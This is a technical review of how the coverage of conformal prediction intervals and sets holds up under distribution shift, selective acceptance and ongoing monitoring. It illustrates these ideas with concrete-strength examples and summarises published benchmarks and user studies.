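In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes at each input stays the same. The rule's pointwise coverage p(x) is therefore unchanged, but its overall coverage can change because that is an average of p(x) weighted by how often each input occurs. The earlier rule covers 94% of ordinary mixes and 74% of high-strength ones, so if high-strength mixes go from a fifth of all batches to half, its overall coverage falls from 90% to 84%.

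A covariate shift does not change coverage if pointwise coverage is the same at every input. Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026), in *SteelAgent*, give the example of a model whose absolute error is exactly one at every input. Intervals with a half-width of one around its predictions always contain the true value, however much the inputs change.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. If the new cement makes every batch 10 MPa weaker, the recipes look the same, but the ±8.2 MPa intervals cover only 36% of strengths instead of 90% (for normal errors with a standard deviation of 5 MPa). Such a change can also raise coverage, for instance if the noise decreases.

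Ramos and colleagues describe a change in the new cases as a map from old coverage to new coverage. If errors are normally distributed and grow by a fifth, coverage falls from 95% to 90%, from 90% to 83%, and from 80% to 71%. The map applies to every calibrated rule, including those whose coverage was already below 90% because of chance variation in their calibration set.

Extrapolation is harder to classify. Concrete may follow the same chemistry at 90 days as at 28, so the relation may not have changed, but a laboratory that has tested only young concrete has no data on the relation at 90 days.

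### Intervals and shifted images in 2020

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) published an early large study of coverage for neural networks, *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*. They computed 95% prediction intervals on nine of the ten standard regression datasets, using random splits without shift. Coverage ranged from 39% to 92% for an ensemble of 40 networks and from 36% to 92% for dropout. Both methods used the range of the networks' predictions as the interval, which leaves out data noise. A Bayesian method that fits a simple distribution to the weights covered 91% to 98%. On the power plant data, its intervals were four times as wide as the ensemble's and covered 96% of outcomes, while the ensemble's covered 40%.

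The tests under changed conditions used image classifiers, so they do not directly measure the coverage of regression intervals. For each image, Kompa and colleagues formed the smallest set of labels whose predicted probabilities added up to at least 95%, then checked whether it contained the correct label. They rotated handwritten digits (MNIST), slid images sideways, and applied 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities to two photograph collections (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). The table shows the results for ensembles, averaged over all degrees of change.

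| Images and change | Coverage, before → after | Labels per set, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated | 99.8% → 51.6% | 1.0 → 2.1 |
| Digits, slid sideways | 99.8% → 54.2% | 1.0 → 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, slid sideways | 99.2% → 98.1% | 1.5 → 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 99.2% → 91.1% | 1.5 → 2.4 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 97.0% → 92.3% | 13.1 → 105.4 |

The sets grew in every case, but usually not enough to keep 95% coverage. The Bayesian method had the best coverage on rotated digits, 71%, with sets of almost five of the ten labels. The averages for digits include severe changes, such as rotations that turn a 6 into a 9, so they are little help in judging coverage under mild changes. All the methods still had at least 95% coverage after a rotation of 15 degrees.

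### Twelve image datasets in 2023

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested regression intervals directly in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* Their benchmark has eight image datasets in which conditions change between training and testing. They added four variants of the synthetic datasets, including two with no change in conditions for comparison. Each dataset has between 6,592 and 20,614 training images, and the network predicts one number per image, such as the area of a skin lesion.

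The study compared five ways to produce 90% intervals: constant-width conformal prediction, an ensemble of five ordinary networks, a network that predicts a mean and variance, an ensemble of five such networks, and quantile regression. It calibrated every method on validation images from the training population, so coverage there was exactly 90% before conditions changed.

They also tried flagging unusual inputs. One version fits a mixture of four normal distributions to the network's internal features for the training images. It gives no interval for a new image whose features are less probable under this mixture than those of 95% of the validation images. The last two columns of the table refer to the network that predicts a mean and variance.

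| Task and change | Coverage, range of five methods | Mean–variance network | With unusual images flagged (share answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, no change | 90–91% | 90% | 91% (95%) |
| Cell counts, trained on 51–150, tested on 1–200 | 50–59% | 54% | 89% (54%) |
| Cell counts, middle range missing in training | 64–71% | 66% | 89% (49%) |
| Chair angles, no change | 90–91% | 90% | 90% (97%) |
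| Chair angles, trained on 15–75°, tested on 0–90° | 61–66% | 62% | 90% (66%) |
| Chair angles, 30–60° missing in training | 66–75% | 69% | 91% (65%) |
| Wealth from satellite images, other African countries | 82–87% | 84% | 85% (94%) |
| Heart volume, trained on contracted hearts, tested on filled ones | 60–80% | 73% | 75% (71%) |
| Brain tumour area, random split of scans | 87–89% | 87% | 88% (97%) |
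| Skin lesion area, Austria to Australia | 71–82% | 80% | 82% (85%) |
| Cell nuclei area, other hospitals | 55–84% | 59% | 60% (91%) |
| Building area, two US cities to rural Austria | 64–81% | 70% | 77% (65%) |

The mixture formula explains the second row well. About half of the test images show counts within the training range. If the intervals cover 90% of those, total coverage of 50% to 59% implies that they cover about 10% to 27% of the rest. The flagged version gave intervals for 54% of the images, and 89% of those intervals covered the true count, which suggests that it rejected nearly all the images with counts outside the training range.

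On the real images, flagging helped much less. For heart volumes, the method rejected 29% of images and raised coverage by only two percentage points. Another version, which flags images far from their nearest neighbours in the training set, lowered coverage on the building images from 70% to 65%. Gustafsson and colleagues do not know why the results differ so much between synthetic and real images, but suggest that real ones may need a better model of which inputs are usual.

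Wider intervals did not reliably help either. On the heart images, the ensemble of mean–variance networks covered 80% of outcomes and constant-width conformal prediction covered 60%, although the ensemble's intervals were narrower (40 against 47 on the validation images). On the nuclei images, the ensemble's intervals were wider, but they covered 55% of outcomes, compared with 84% for conformal prediction. Even at a nominal level of 95%, coverage fell clearly short on all the real datasets in that test except the brain scans.

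The brain scans come closest to a real dataset in which conditions did not change, because the test scans were chosen at random. Their coverage shortfall of one to three points may be due to chance, since many images come from the same scan and so the effective sample size is much smaller than the 6,252 test images.

### Engineering tests in 2026

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with 95% intervals. For each dataset they used three conditions: a random split, a mild shift with new cases leaning towards one end of a variable such as temperature, and a severe shift. On five datasets the severe shift is extrapolation, such as from concrete at most 28 days old to older concrete. The other two, jet engines with a new kind of fault and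 an air-quality sensor entering its first winter, involve a change in the relation between inputs and output.

| Method | Random split | Mild shift | Severe shift | Mean width, severe shift (share of outcome range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal, decision trees | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
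| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |

Under a mild shift, some groups lost more coverage than the average. The ensemble's coverage in its worst group, for example, was 81%. Under a severe shift, coverage averaged 46% for the extrapolation datasets and 81% for the two datasets with a change of relation, so the kind of change mattered more than the choice of method. Seven datasets are too few to conclude that extrapolation is always worse.

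The way a model extrapolates explains some of the failures. Decision trees predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. A tree-based method trained on buildings with window area up to 25% of floor area predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40%, the same as at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Tree-based intervals contained the true load for only 2% to 4% of these buildings. Conformal calibration could not correct this, because it adds a margin learned from data where the predictions were still good. The Gaussian process widens its intervals away from the data, but by an amount that depends on its assumed smoothness. On the ship propulsion data, one setting gave 100% coverage with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes.

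Lawal and colleagues also tuned every method on the old data. The gains from tuning carried over to new cases from the same population and to cases under a mild shift, but had practically no correlation (0.04) with gains under a severe shift.

Volkov and colleagues tested 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel. Their model uses decision trees, not a neural network, but the comparison isolates the effect of the choice of test set well. The intervals covered 91.0% of outcomes with a random split, 83.1% for unseen grades of steel, 76.1% for unseen families of steel, and 37.6% for measurements from unseen sources. Although coverage fell by more than half between the random split and unseen sources, the mean width grew only 9%, from 378 MPa to 412 MPa.

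Coverage can fall even when the only change is a new patient or a new machine of the same kind. New patients may have lowered coverage in the blood-pressure test by Bench and colleagues. In a jet-engine study by Lawal and colleagues, split conformal intervals covered 96% of outcomes for new engines when the calibration data came from engines kept entirely out of training, but only 90% when the same engines supplied both training and calibration records. The model makes smaller errors on engines it was trained on, so calibrating on those engines makes the intervals too narrow for new ones.

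### Reweighting the calibration cases

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new population. It works as follows.

1. For every calibration input and for the new input x, calculate w(x), the density of that input in the new population divided by its density in the old one.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of them all, including the new input's own weight.
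3. Sort the calibration errors and add up their weights from the smallest error upwards. Take the error at which the total reaches 1 − α as q̂.
4. Report f̂(x) ± q̂. If the calibration weights never add up to 1 − α, report an infinite interval.

Ryan Tibshirani and three co-authors proved the guarantee in 2019, and *KMM-CP* (2026) restates it. Coverage in the new population is at least 1 − α if the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged, the weights are correct, and every kind of input in the new population was also possible in the old one. Like the ordinary conformal guarantee, this one holds on average over calibration sets.

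If 80 of 100 calibration batches are ordinary concrete and 20 are high-strength, but half of next year's batches will be high-strength, each ordinary batch gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each high-strength batch gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With normally distributed errors that fit the earlier coverage figures, this weighting increases the half-width from about 8.2 to 9.9 MPa, which raises average coverage from 84% back to 90%. Coverage is still uneven, at about 98% for ordinary batches and 82% for high-strength ones.

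Reweighting also reduces the amount of information in the calibration set. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this, and here it is 64 instead of 100. When some weights are very large, some theoretical bounds can be much worse than the effective sample size suggests. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where the weight is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds that use only the largest weight are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although the effective sample size falls by only about a sixth.

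The true weights are usually unknown, but a classifier can estimate them without new outcomes. The tester trains the classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converts its predicted probabilities into density ratios. An error in the weights has the same effect as calibrating for a slightly wrong population, so *Calibrated for Which Policy?* can again bound the loss of coverage by a total variation distance. If the laboratory expects 40% high-strength mixes and gets 50%, the distance is 0.1 and coverage is at least 80%, though in the example it would be about 88%.

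Lawal and colleagues tested this method with estimated weights. Under a mild shift, it covered 90% to 97% of the cases for which it gave a finite interval. But when the effective sample size was small, it often gave infinite intervals. The yacht data had an effective sample size of 7, and 76% of the intervals were infinite. Better weights would not have helped, since exact weights produced slightly more infinite intervals than estimated ones, 28% against 26% on average.

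For extrapolation, the method returned infinite intervals for 98% of cases, which is reasonable because the calibration errors contain no information about the new region. On older concrete, it returned about eight finite intervals per run, and only 67% of them contained the true value. For the two changes of relation, 95% and 97% of the finite intervals contained the true value, but the guarantee does not apply there, so these results may not carry over to other changes.

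### Giving recent cases more weight

If conditions drift over time, recent calibration cases probably resemble the next case more than old ones do. Barber and colleagues use the same weighted procedure, but choose the weights in advance instead of estimating a density ratio. The new case gets weight 1, the most recent calibration case gets ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with ρ slightly below 1. With ρ = 0.99, a long series provides about as much information as 199 equally weighted cases.

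For independent cases, coverage is lower than 1 − α by at most

2 × Σ w̃ᵢ × TV(case i, new case)

where w̃ᵢ is the share of the total weight on case i. This bound needs no assumption about what kind of change occurs, but it is useful only if the heavily weighted cases are similar to the new one. If the distance grows by at most ε with each step back in time, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this is two percentage points. If conditions changed abruptly k cases ago and have been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ, which is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300. A smaller ρ forgets old conditions faster but makes the intervals wider and less stable.

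Barber and colleagues tested the weights with linear regression, not neural networks, on simulated data and on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999. They used 90% intervals and set ρ to 0.99.

| Data | Equal weights | Recent cases weighted in calibration | Weighted in calibration and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
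| Electricity, real order | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity, shuffled order | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

After shuffling made the electricity records exchangeable, ordinary conformal prediction had almost exactly 90% coverage, so the original shortfall came from changes over time. Weighting the training cases as well let the model adapt to changes, which made the intervals narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction in all three tests with changes.

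A simpler alternative is to calibrate only on a sliding window of recent errors. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) describes a version for time series whose coverage is approximately correct if the errors keep the same distribution over time and the dependence between them weakens as the time between them grows. Other methods adjust the nominal level after each observed outcome, so they need to keep receiving outcomes during use.

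### Building in a margin for limited change

A laboratory that assumes a maximum total variation distance δ can calibrate at the level 1 − α + δ. If δ is 0.05, calibrating at 95% ensures average coverage of at least 90% after the change. With normal errors, this widens the intervals from ±8.2 to ±9.8 MPa. If δ is 0.10 or more, the required level is at least 100% and the intervals are infinite. For 99% intervals, this happens once δ reaches 0.01.

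The bound must allow for the worst change of that size, where every affected case turns from a hit into a miss. Barber and colleagues give another bound that multiplies the miss rate instead of adding to it. This works better at high nominal levels but requires stronger assumptions about how the data are contaminated. Ramos and colleagues cite newer methods that compare error distributions by how far the errors move instead of by total variation, including one that uses unlabelled new cases to reduce the loss of coverage. Someone still has to judge how large the change might be, because it can't be determined from last year's test set.

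### What unlabelled cases reveal and what needs labels

Before anyone crushes a sample, the tester can use next year's recipes to check whether the mix of inputs has changed and whether some recipes lie outside the range of the training data. If the relation between recipe and strength is unchanged, the recipes also provide the weights for conformal prediction, and the tester can reweight last year's hits and misses in the same way to estimate the new coverage. The effective sample size then indicates how much last year's data can contribute.

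Wider intervals are another possible warning sign. In Kompa and colleagues' test, the Bayesian method's label sets grew as the digits moved further from their original position, with a correlation of 0.9. But this depends on the method, and constant-width conformal intervals can't give this warning.

No amount of unlabelled data can show whether the relation has changed. The weaker cement in the earlier example reduces coverage from 90% to 36%, even though the recipes are the same. Similarly, at most 1.6% of the air-quality sensor's later readings were outside the earlier range for any input variable, but the ensemble's coverage fell from at least 93% on held-out readings from the earlier months to between 77% and 84% from December to March.

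A tester can detect a large shortfall in coverage with a few new labels, particularly by choosing the right cases. In the mixture with 82% overall coverage, a test of 100 random new batches has about a 74% chance of showing that coverage is below 90%, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the laboratory can recognise the unfamiliar fifth of batches and tests 20 of them, 15 or fewer hits would be enough to show that coverage for that group is below 90%. With true coverage of 50%, this happens 99% of the time. The result would apply only to the unfamiliar batches, and the laboratory would need to know their share of production to calculate overall coverage.

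The laboratory can also use new labels to recalibrate the intervals, but it then needs further labels to test them.

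## Using intervals to accept or defer predictions

A network saves a laboratory work only if the laboratory can skip crushing samples from batches whose predictions look safe enough. The laboratory therefore needs a rule for which intervals to act on.

A width rule accepts a prediction if its interval is narrower than some limit, such as 16 MPa. A threshold rule accepts it if the whole interval lies on the safe side of a requirement. If a building needs 30 MPa, a batch with an interval of 31.8 to 48.2 MPa passes and one with an interval of 28 to 44 MPa does not. Predictions that fail the rule go to a person or a slower method, here the crushing machine. With constant-width intervals, a width rule accepts either every batch or none, and a threshold rule is just a cut-off on the prediction.

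Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, describe uses of both rules. Drug developers predict how strongly candidate molecules bind to a target, and may pursue only those whose prediction sets contain only high values. Olsson and colleagues propose that a person review only the clinical cases where the set of possible diagnoses is too large. Kladny and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use several uncertainty limits to choose between immediate action, further tests and monitoring.

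### Coverage among the accepted cases

Suppose the laboratory scores 1,000 batches and its width rule accepts half of them.

| | Batches | Hits | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 500 | 420 | 80 | 84% |
| Deferred | 500 | 480 | 20 | 96% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The coverage score for all batches is 0.90, but the laboratory relies only on the accepted intervals, and 16% of those do not contain the true value. The higher coverage of the deferred batches does not make up for this, because the laboratory crushes samples from them anyway.

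The miss rate among accepted cases could be higher if the rule accepted fewer of them, because coverage in a small group can be far below the average. Jin and Ren cite an analysis of real drug discovery data in which the prediction sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%. Among the molecules whose set contained only the label "active", more than 30% were in fact inactive. The two figures are compatible if such sets are rare. A 1% miss rate allows 100 misses in 10,000 molecules, and if all 100 occur among 300 molecules labeled only "active", a third of those 300 sets are wrong.

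Selection can raise coverage as well as lower it. In Jin and Ren's applications to drug discovery and health risks, ordinary conformal sets covered too few of the selected cases under some selection rules and too many under others. If coverage were 90% at every input, a rule that uses only the inputs could not change it, but no method can guarantee such uniform coverage without assumptions.

### Why narrow intervals are often too narrow

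An interval can be narrow because the outcome is easy to predict or because the network has underestimated its uncertainty, and a rule that accepts predictions with narrow intervals will accept them in both cases.

In the extreme case, every difference in interval width is a mistake. Suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 MPa for every batch, but the network gives intervals of ±7.0 MPa for half of the batches and ±10.3 MPa for the rest. The narrower intervals cover 84% of strengths and the wider ones 96%, as in the table. Accepting only intervals within ±8 MPa then selects exactly the batches whose uncertainty the network underestimated.

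Usually some of the variation in interval width reflects real differences in noise. Suppose these differences and errors in the network's estimates contribute equally to the variation (on a logarithmic scale, with normal distributions). An interval that is 20% narrower than usual then typically belongs to a batch whose noise is only 11% lower than usual. If intervals of the usual width have 90% coverage, this one has about 86%. A stricter width limit increases the coverage shortfall among accepted cases, but the shortfall is small if the network's estimates are nearly exact.

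Threshold rules have a similar problem, because coverage can depend on the prediction. Suppose batch strengths vary around 40 MPa with a standard deviation of 5 MPa, and the network's errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to the true strength. Intervals of ±8.2 MPa cover 90% of all batches. But a prediction of 50 MPa is likely to reflect both a strong batch and an overestimate, and batches with that prediction average only 45 MPa. Their interval, 41.8 to 58.2 MPa, covers 82% of them, and nearly all the misses are dangerous ones, with true strength below the lower end. If the building needs 40 MPa, 8% of these batches are too weak, compared with the 2% expected from normal errors around 50 MPa.

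A change in conditions can also make a network's uncertainty unreliable for deciding which predictions to accept. Gustafsson and colleagues tested a rule that accepted an image only if the network's predicted variance was below the 95th percentile for the validation images. When they changed the range of cell counts or chair angles, the rule raised coverage among the accepted images only slightly, and much less than flagging unusual inputs did.

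### Scoring the accepted cases

The most direct remedy is to freeze the intervals and the acceptance rule, then collect fresh labels for accepted cases only. The earlier binomial thresholds, such as 916 hits in 1,000 to show 90% coverage, apply to these cases. If true coverage among accepted batches is 84%, a test of 200 of them has about an 80% chance of showing that coverage is below 90%.

If a rule accepts one batch in five, the laboratory has to screen about 5,000 batches to find 1,000 for this test, but it needs to crush samples only from the accepted ones. It has to randomly select and test some batches that would otherwise, under the rule, go untested. If it changes the width limit after seeing the results, it needs new labels again.

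### Calibrating for the selected group

Scoring reveals a shortfall but does not correct it. To correct it, the laboratory can recalibrate on cases that resemble the accepted ones. If acceptance depends only on the inputs and a fixed limit, such as a cap on the network's own uncertainty estimate, it applies the same rule to the calibration set and calculates q̂ from the cases that pass. For any new case that passes, the guarantee is then

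P(Y ∈ Ĉ(X) | case accepted) ≥ 1 − α

averaged over calibration sets. Only the accepted calibration cases count towards the sample size. If 200 out of 1,000 pass, the beta law gives the coverage of accepted cases a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.95 points for overall coverage with all 1,000. The earlier minimum of 29 calibration cases, for 95% confidence that one particular rule reaches 90%, also counts only accepted cases.

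Recalibration may widen accepted intervals beyond the limit set by a width rule. In the example where all the errors have the same spread, it widens them from ±7.0 to ±8.2 MPa, which gives the right coverage but exceeds the ±8 MPa limit for acting on a prediction. Jin and Ren first select cases by their preliminary intervals, then calculate new intervals for them. They mention concurrent work by Gazin and colleagues that calibrates the selection and the intervals together.

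Some selection rules compare cases with one another. Suppose the laboratory wants the ten batches with the highest predicted strength out of 100. Whether a batch is among them depends on the other 99, so there is no fixed limit to apply to the calibration cases. Jin and Ren solve this by putting each calibration case in the place of the selected batch and running the selection again. If the calibration case would also have been selected, it joins a reference set, and the errors in that set determine the new interval. The guarantee holds for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases, provided that calibration and new cases are exchangeable. A very strict rule can leave too few cases in the reference set for a useful interval.

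The method in *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) also calibrates on selected cases but controls the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected cases whose intervals miss the true value. The share counts as zero if no case is selected. Jin and Ren point out that this requirement is weak when there is only one new case. If a rule selects the case 10% of the time and the interval always misses when it does, the false coverage rate is only 10%, although coverage after selection is zero.

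### Limiting the cost of wrong actions

Many misses are harmless, since the building is still safe if a batch turns out stronger than the upper end of its interval. The laboratory may therefore prefer to limit how often it accepts a batch that is too weak, regardless of the intervals' coverage.

Zwart describes conformal risk control as a way to choose thresholds that keep a specified risk within a limit. Here the laboratory would add a safety margin to the required strength and increase it until

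(weak batches accepted + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ r

on n calibration cases, where r is the permitted rate. For r = 1%, this takes at least 99 cases with no weak batch accepted, and 999 cases allow nine. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and requires exchangeable cases. It also requires that a larger margin never increases the loss, which is true here because a larger margin only removes batches from the accepted group. However, the 1% refers to all batches. If the rule accepts only a fifth of them, as many as 5% of the accepted batches could be too weak.

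An ordinary binomial test can show that the error rate within a particular group is below a permitted level, but dangerous cases are often rare. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested claims about errors that would lead to severely wrong clinical actions in three medical imaging tasks. At a permitted rate of 5%, it certified the overall claim for two tasks, one on COVID-19 and one on the ISIC skin images. At 1% it certified none, and the datasets contain too few severe cases to do so even if there had been no errors. Testing ten claims at once, with a combined 5% risk of certifying a false one, raises the number of error-free cases needed for each claim from 59 to 104 at a permitted rate of 5%, and from 299 to 528 at 1%.

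### Calibrate, freeze and audit

In Zwart's calibrate-and-audit design, the developer calibrates a two-class rule, freezes it, and applies it to an audit set not used in training or calibration. A table then shows the number of audit cases for each combination of the rule's output and the true class. The output can be either label alone, both labels or neither, so the table has eight cells. The user can add up cells to get coverage, the share of deferred cases, the share of wrong decisions, or any similar rate. Exact binomial bounds apply to each rate that the user named beforehand.

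Zwart applied the design to Tox21, a public collection of 12 toxicity assays, using a model based on decision trees. The calibration target was at least 90% coverage in each class, with 90% confidence. The table converts the audit results for two assays, SR-MMP (damage to mitochondria) and NR-AR (the androgen receptor), into numbers per 1,000 molecules. It treats a single label as a decision and both labels as a deferral.

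| Action and outcome | SR-MMP | NR-AR |
|---|---|---|
| Called inactive, correctly | 581 | 73 |
| Called inactive, but active | 11 | 1 |
| Called active, correctly | 106 | 28 |
| Called active, but inactive | 70 | 60 |
| Deferred | 232 | 838 |
| Coverage | 92% | 94% |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 11% | 38% |

NR-AR has slightly higher coverage, but its rule defers more than three times as many molecules, and its error rate on the rest is also more than three times as high. Only 5% of the NR-AR molecules are active, and about two thirds of the molecules that the rule labels active are inactive.

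A set with both labels always contains the true one, so deferrals count as hits. If there are no empty sets, as here, all the misses come from decisions:

miss rate = share of cases decided × error rate among decisions

A rule with 92% coverage could therefore decide 80% of cases and get one in ten of those wrong, or decide 20% and get four in ten wrong. Coverage can also differ when the actions are the same. Zwart shows that changing the thresholds can turn every two-label set into an empty one without affecting the single labels. Coverage for SR-MMP would then fall from 92% to 69%, but a user who defers on both two-label and empty sets would act the same way.

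The two assays are different prediction problems, so the calibration does not explain all of the difference between them. In a second example, Zwart kept the model and the molecules fixed and changed only the calibration. The model predicted which of 319 fat-soluble molecules also dissolve in water. Under one setting, it deferred 785 per 1,000 molecules and wrongly rejected 3 soluble ones. Under another, it deferred 514 and wrongly rejected 12. The settings also had different coverage targets. The ranges for wrong rejections, 0 to 35 and 0 to 58, overlap heavily, so only the difference in deferrals is clear. Zwart treats all these numbers as planning estimates because they come from recalibrating with one molecule left out at a time, not from a separate audit.

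Stronger assurance about coverage led to more deferrals. Averaged over the 12 assays and 100 random splits, ordinary split conformal prediction gave a single label for 52% of molecules, but its coverage was below target in 31% of cases. Zwart's correction for small calibration sets reduced these shortfalls to 7% of cases but gave a single label for only 40% of molecules. A more general and looser bound reduced the shortfalls to 0.5% of cases and gave a single label for 22% of molecules. Rare classes limit the coverage that any correction can guarantee. One assay had an average of only 46 active molecules for calibration, and with that many, no threshold can guarantee more than 95% coverage of active molecules at 90% confidence.

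The audit table also shows when accepting a prediction costs less than deferring it. For NR-AR, 68% of the molecules called active are inactive, so accepting an "active" call costs less on average only if a deferral costs more than 0.68 times as much as a false alarm. For SR-MMP, the threshold is 0.40. If a follow-up test costs half as much as a false alarm, accepting the "active" calls costs less for SR-MMP but deferring them costs less for NR-AR, even though both rules meet the coverage target.

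### Do people decide better with intervals or sets?

Often a person sees the interval or set and makes the final decision. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to that person's goals and strategies, so its value for decisions needs separate evidence.

The best evidence is for sets of labels. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 paid participants from the general public. Each person did one of three tasks: recognising an object shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty.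 The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set and told participants what it was.

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three-label sets in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of individual scores. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-label sets. The type of set had no consistent effect on speed. The conformal sets were smaller, with 1.7 to 2.5 labels on average, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of fewer options from the benefit of knowing how uncertain the model was. On two of the tasks, the model's single best guess was still more accurate than people who had its help, so adding a person does not always improve the result.

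The evidence for intervals around numerical forecasts is weaker. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. A neural network predicted care demand and staff absences for the next 30 days, and participants used the forecasts with and without 95% prediction intervals. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the questions, so the study tests how people read intervals, not whether calibrated intervals help.

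Participants identified the days that needed a staffing change almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 without intervals and 0.94 with them on a scale where 1 is perfect, which left little room for intervals to help. When asked which days had the least certain forecasts of absences, they scored only 0.31, although the answer was the days with the widest bands. Their confidence fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence could be an improvement if people had trusted the forecasts too much, but people who misread the bands can't tell which days' forecasts to trust less. The score on absences rose to 0.50 when participants saw past forecasts next to actual demand, but everyone saw that version last, so practice may explain some of the gain. Rollwagen and colleagues also describe an earlier qualitative study of 17 lay people who predicted house prices, in which information about uncertainty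 encouraged more careful reasoning and less reliance on the model.

Experts can also accept wrong predictions even when they see a measure of uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells alongside its uncertainty scores, and agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores by design, so those scores were misleading. The study did not test experts without the scores, so it does not show whether the scores helped.

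Deferral works best if the person or method that takes over is good at the deferred cases. A crushing machine measures an unfamiliar mix as accurately as a familiar one, but people may struggle with the same cases as the model. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, even unaided participants were less accurate on cases where the model produced larger sets. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor therefore needs to measure the doctor's accuracy on those cases, because it may be lower than on ordinary ones.

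## Coverage checks on models in use

Once a network is in use, each new outcome falls either inside or outside its predicted interval. A laboratory that crushes samples from some of its batches can therefore keep checking whether its 90% intervals still cover 90% of strengths. The binomial thresholds for a single test set don't work for this, because the laboratory checks the results repeatedly and may act as soon as they look bad. Some methods also use the new outcomes to adjust the intervals, which changes what the coverage score means.

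### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the laboratory tests each week's batches separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If coverage is exactly 90% all year, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Pooling all the results so far reduces the problem but does not remove it. The pooled score still varies around 90%, and it can cross the limit by chance at any check. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced checks raise the risk of a false alarm to about 19%, and 50 checks raise it to about 32%. If the laboratory keeps checking indefinitely, it is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

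The ordinary test relies on a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if coverage is right. A p-value is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, as *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) points out. The laboratory could divide the 5% risk by the number of planned looks, but it would have to set that number beforehand, and planning many looks would make each test very weak.

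An earlier version of *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitored models with confidence intervals calculated over a sliding window of recent cases. Those intervals limited the risk of error in each window separately, so the chance of at least one false alarm over a long period exceeded the stated level. The current version replaces those results.

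### A betting test

A different kind of test stays valid however often the laboratory looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the miss rate is higher than α. After each case, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(m − α)

where m is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and λ is the size of the bet. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, each hit multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and each miss multiplies it by 1.9. The laboratory raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

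The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% because the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1. If each case has a 10% chance of being a miss, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the chance is lower, the expected multiplier is below 1. Stopping on reaching 20 can't push the expected wealth above 1, because it only replaces the later multipliers with 1.

Let P be the probability that the wealth has reached 20 by case n. Wealth is never negative, so its average is at least 20P. Since the average is also at most 1, P is at most 1/20, or 5%. The bound doesn't depend on n, so it holds even if monitoring never ends. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939.

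The gambler may change λ over time, as long as each bet depends only on past observations. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) sets the same condition. λ must lie between 0 and 1/α, which is 10 here, because a hit could make the wealth negative if λ were larger.

Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, reaches the same test by comparing the probability of the observed hits and misses under the promised coverage with their probability under a lower coverage. To test 90% against 80%, he would multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by 0.8/0.9 for each hit and by 0.2/0.1 for each miss, which is the betting test with λ = 1.11.

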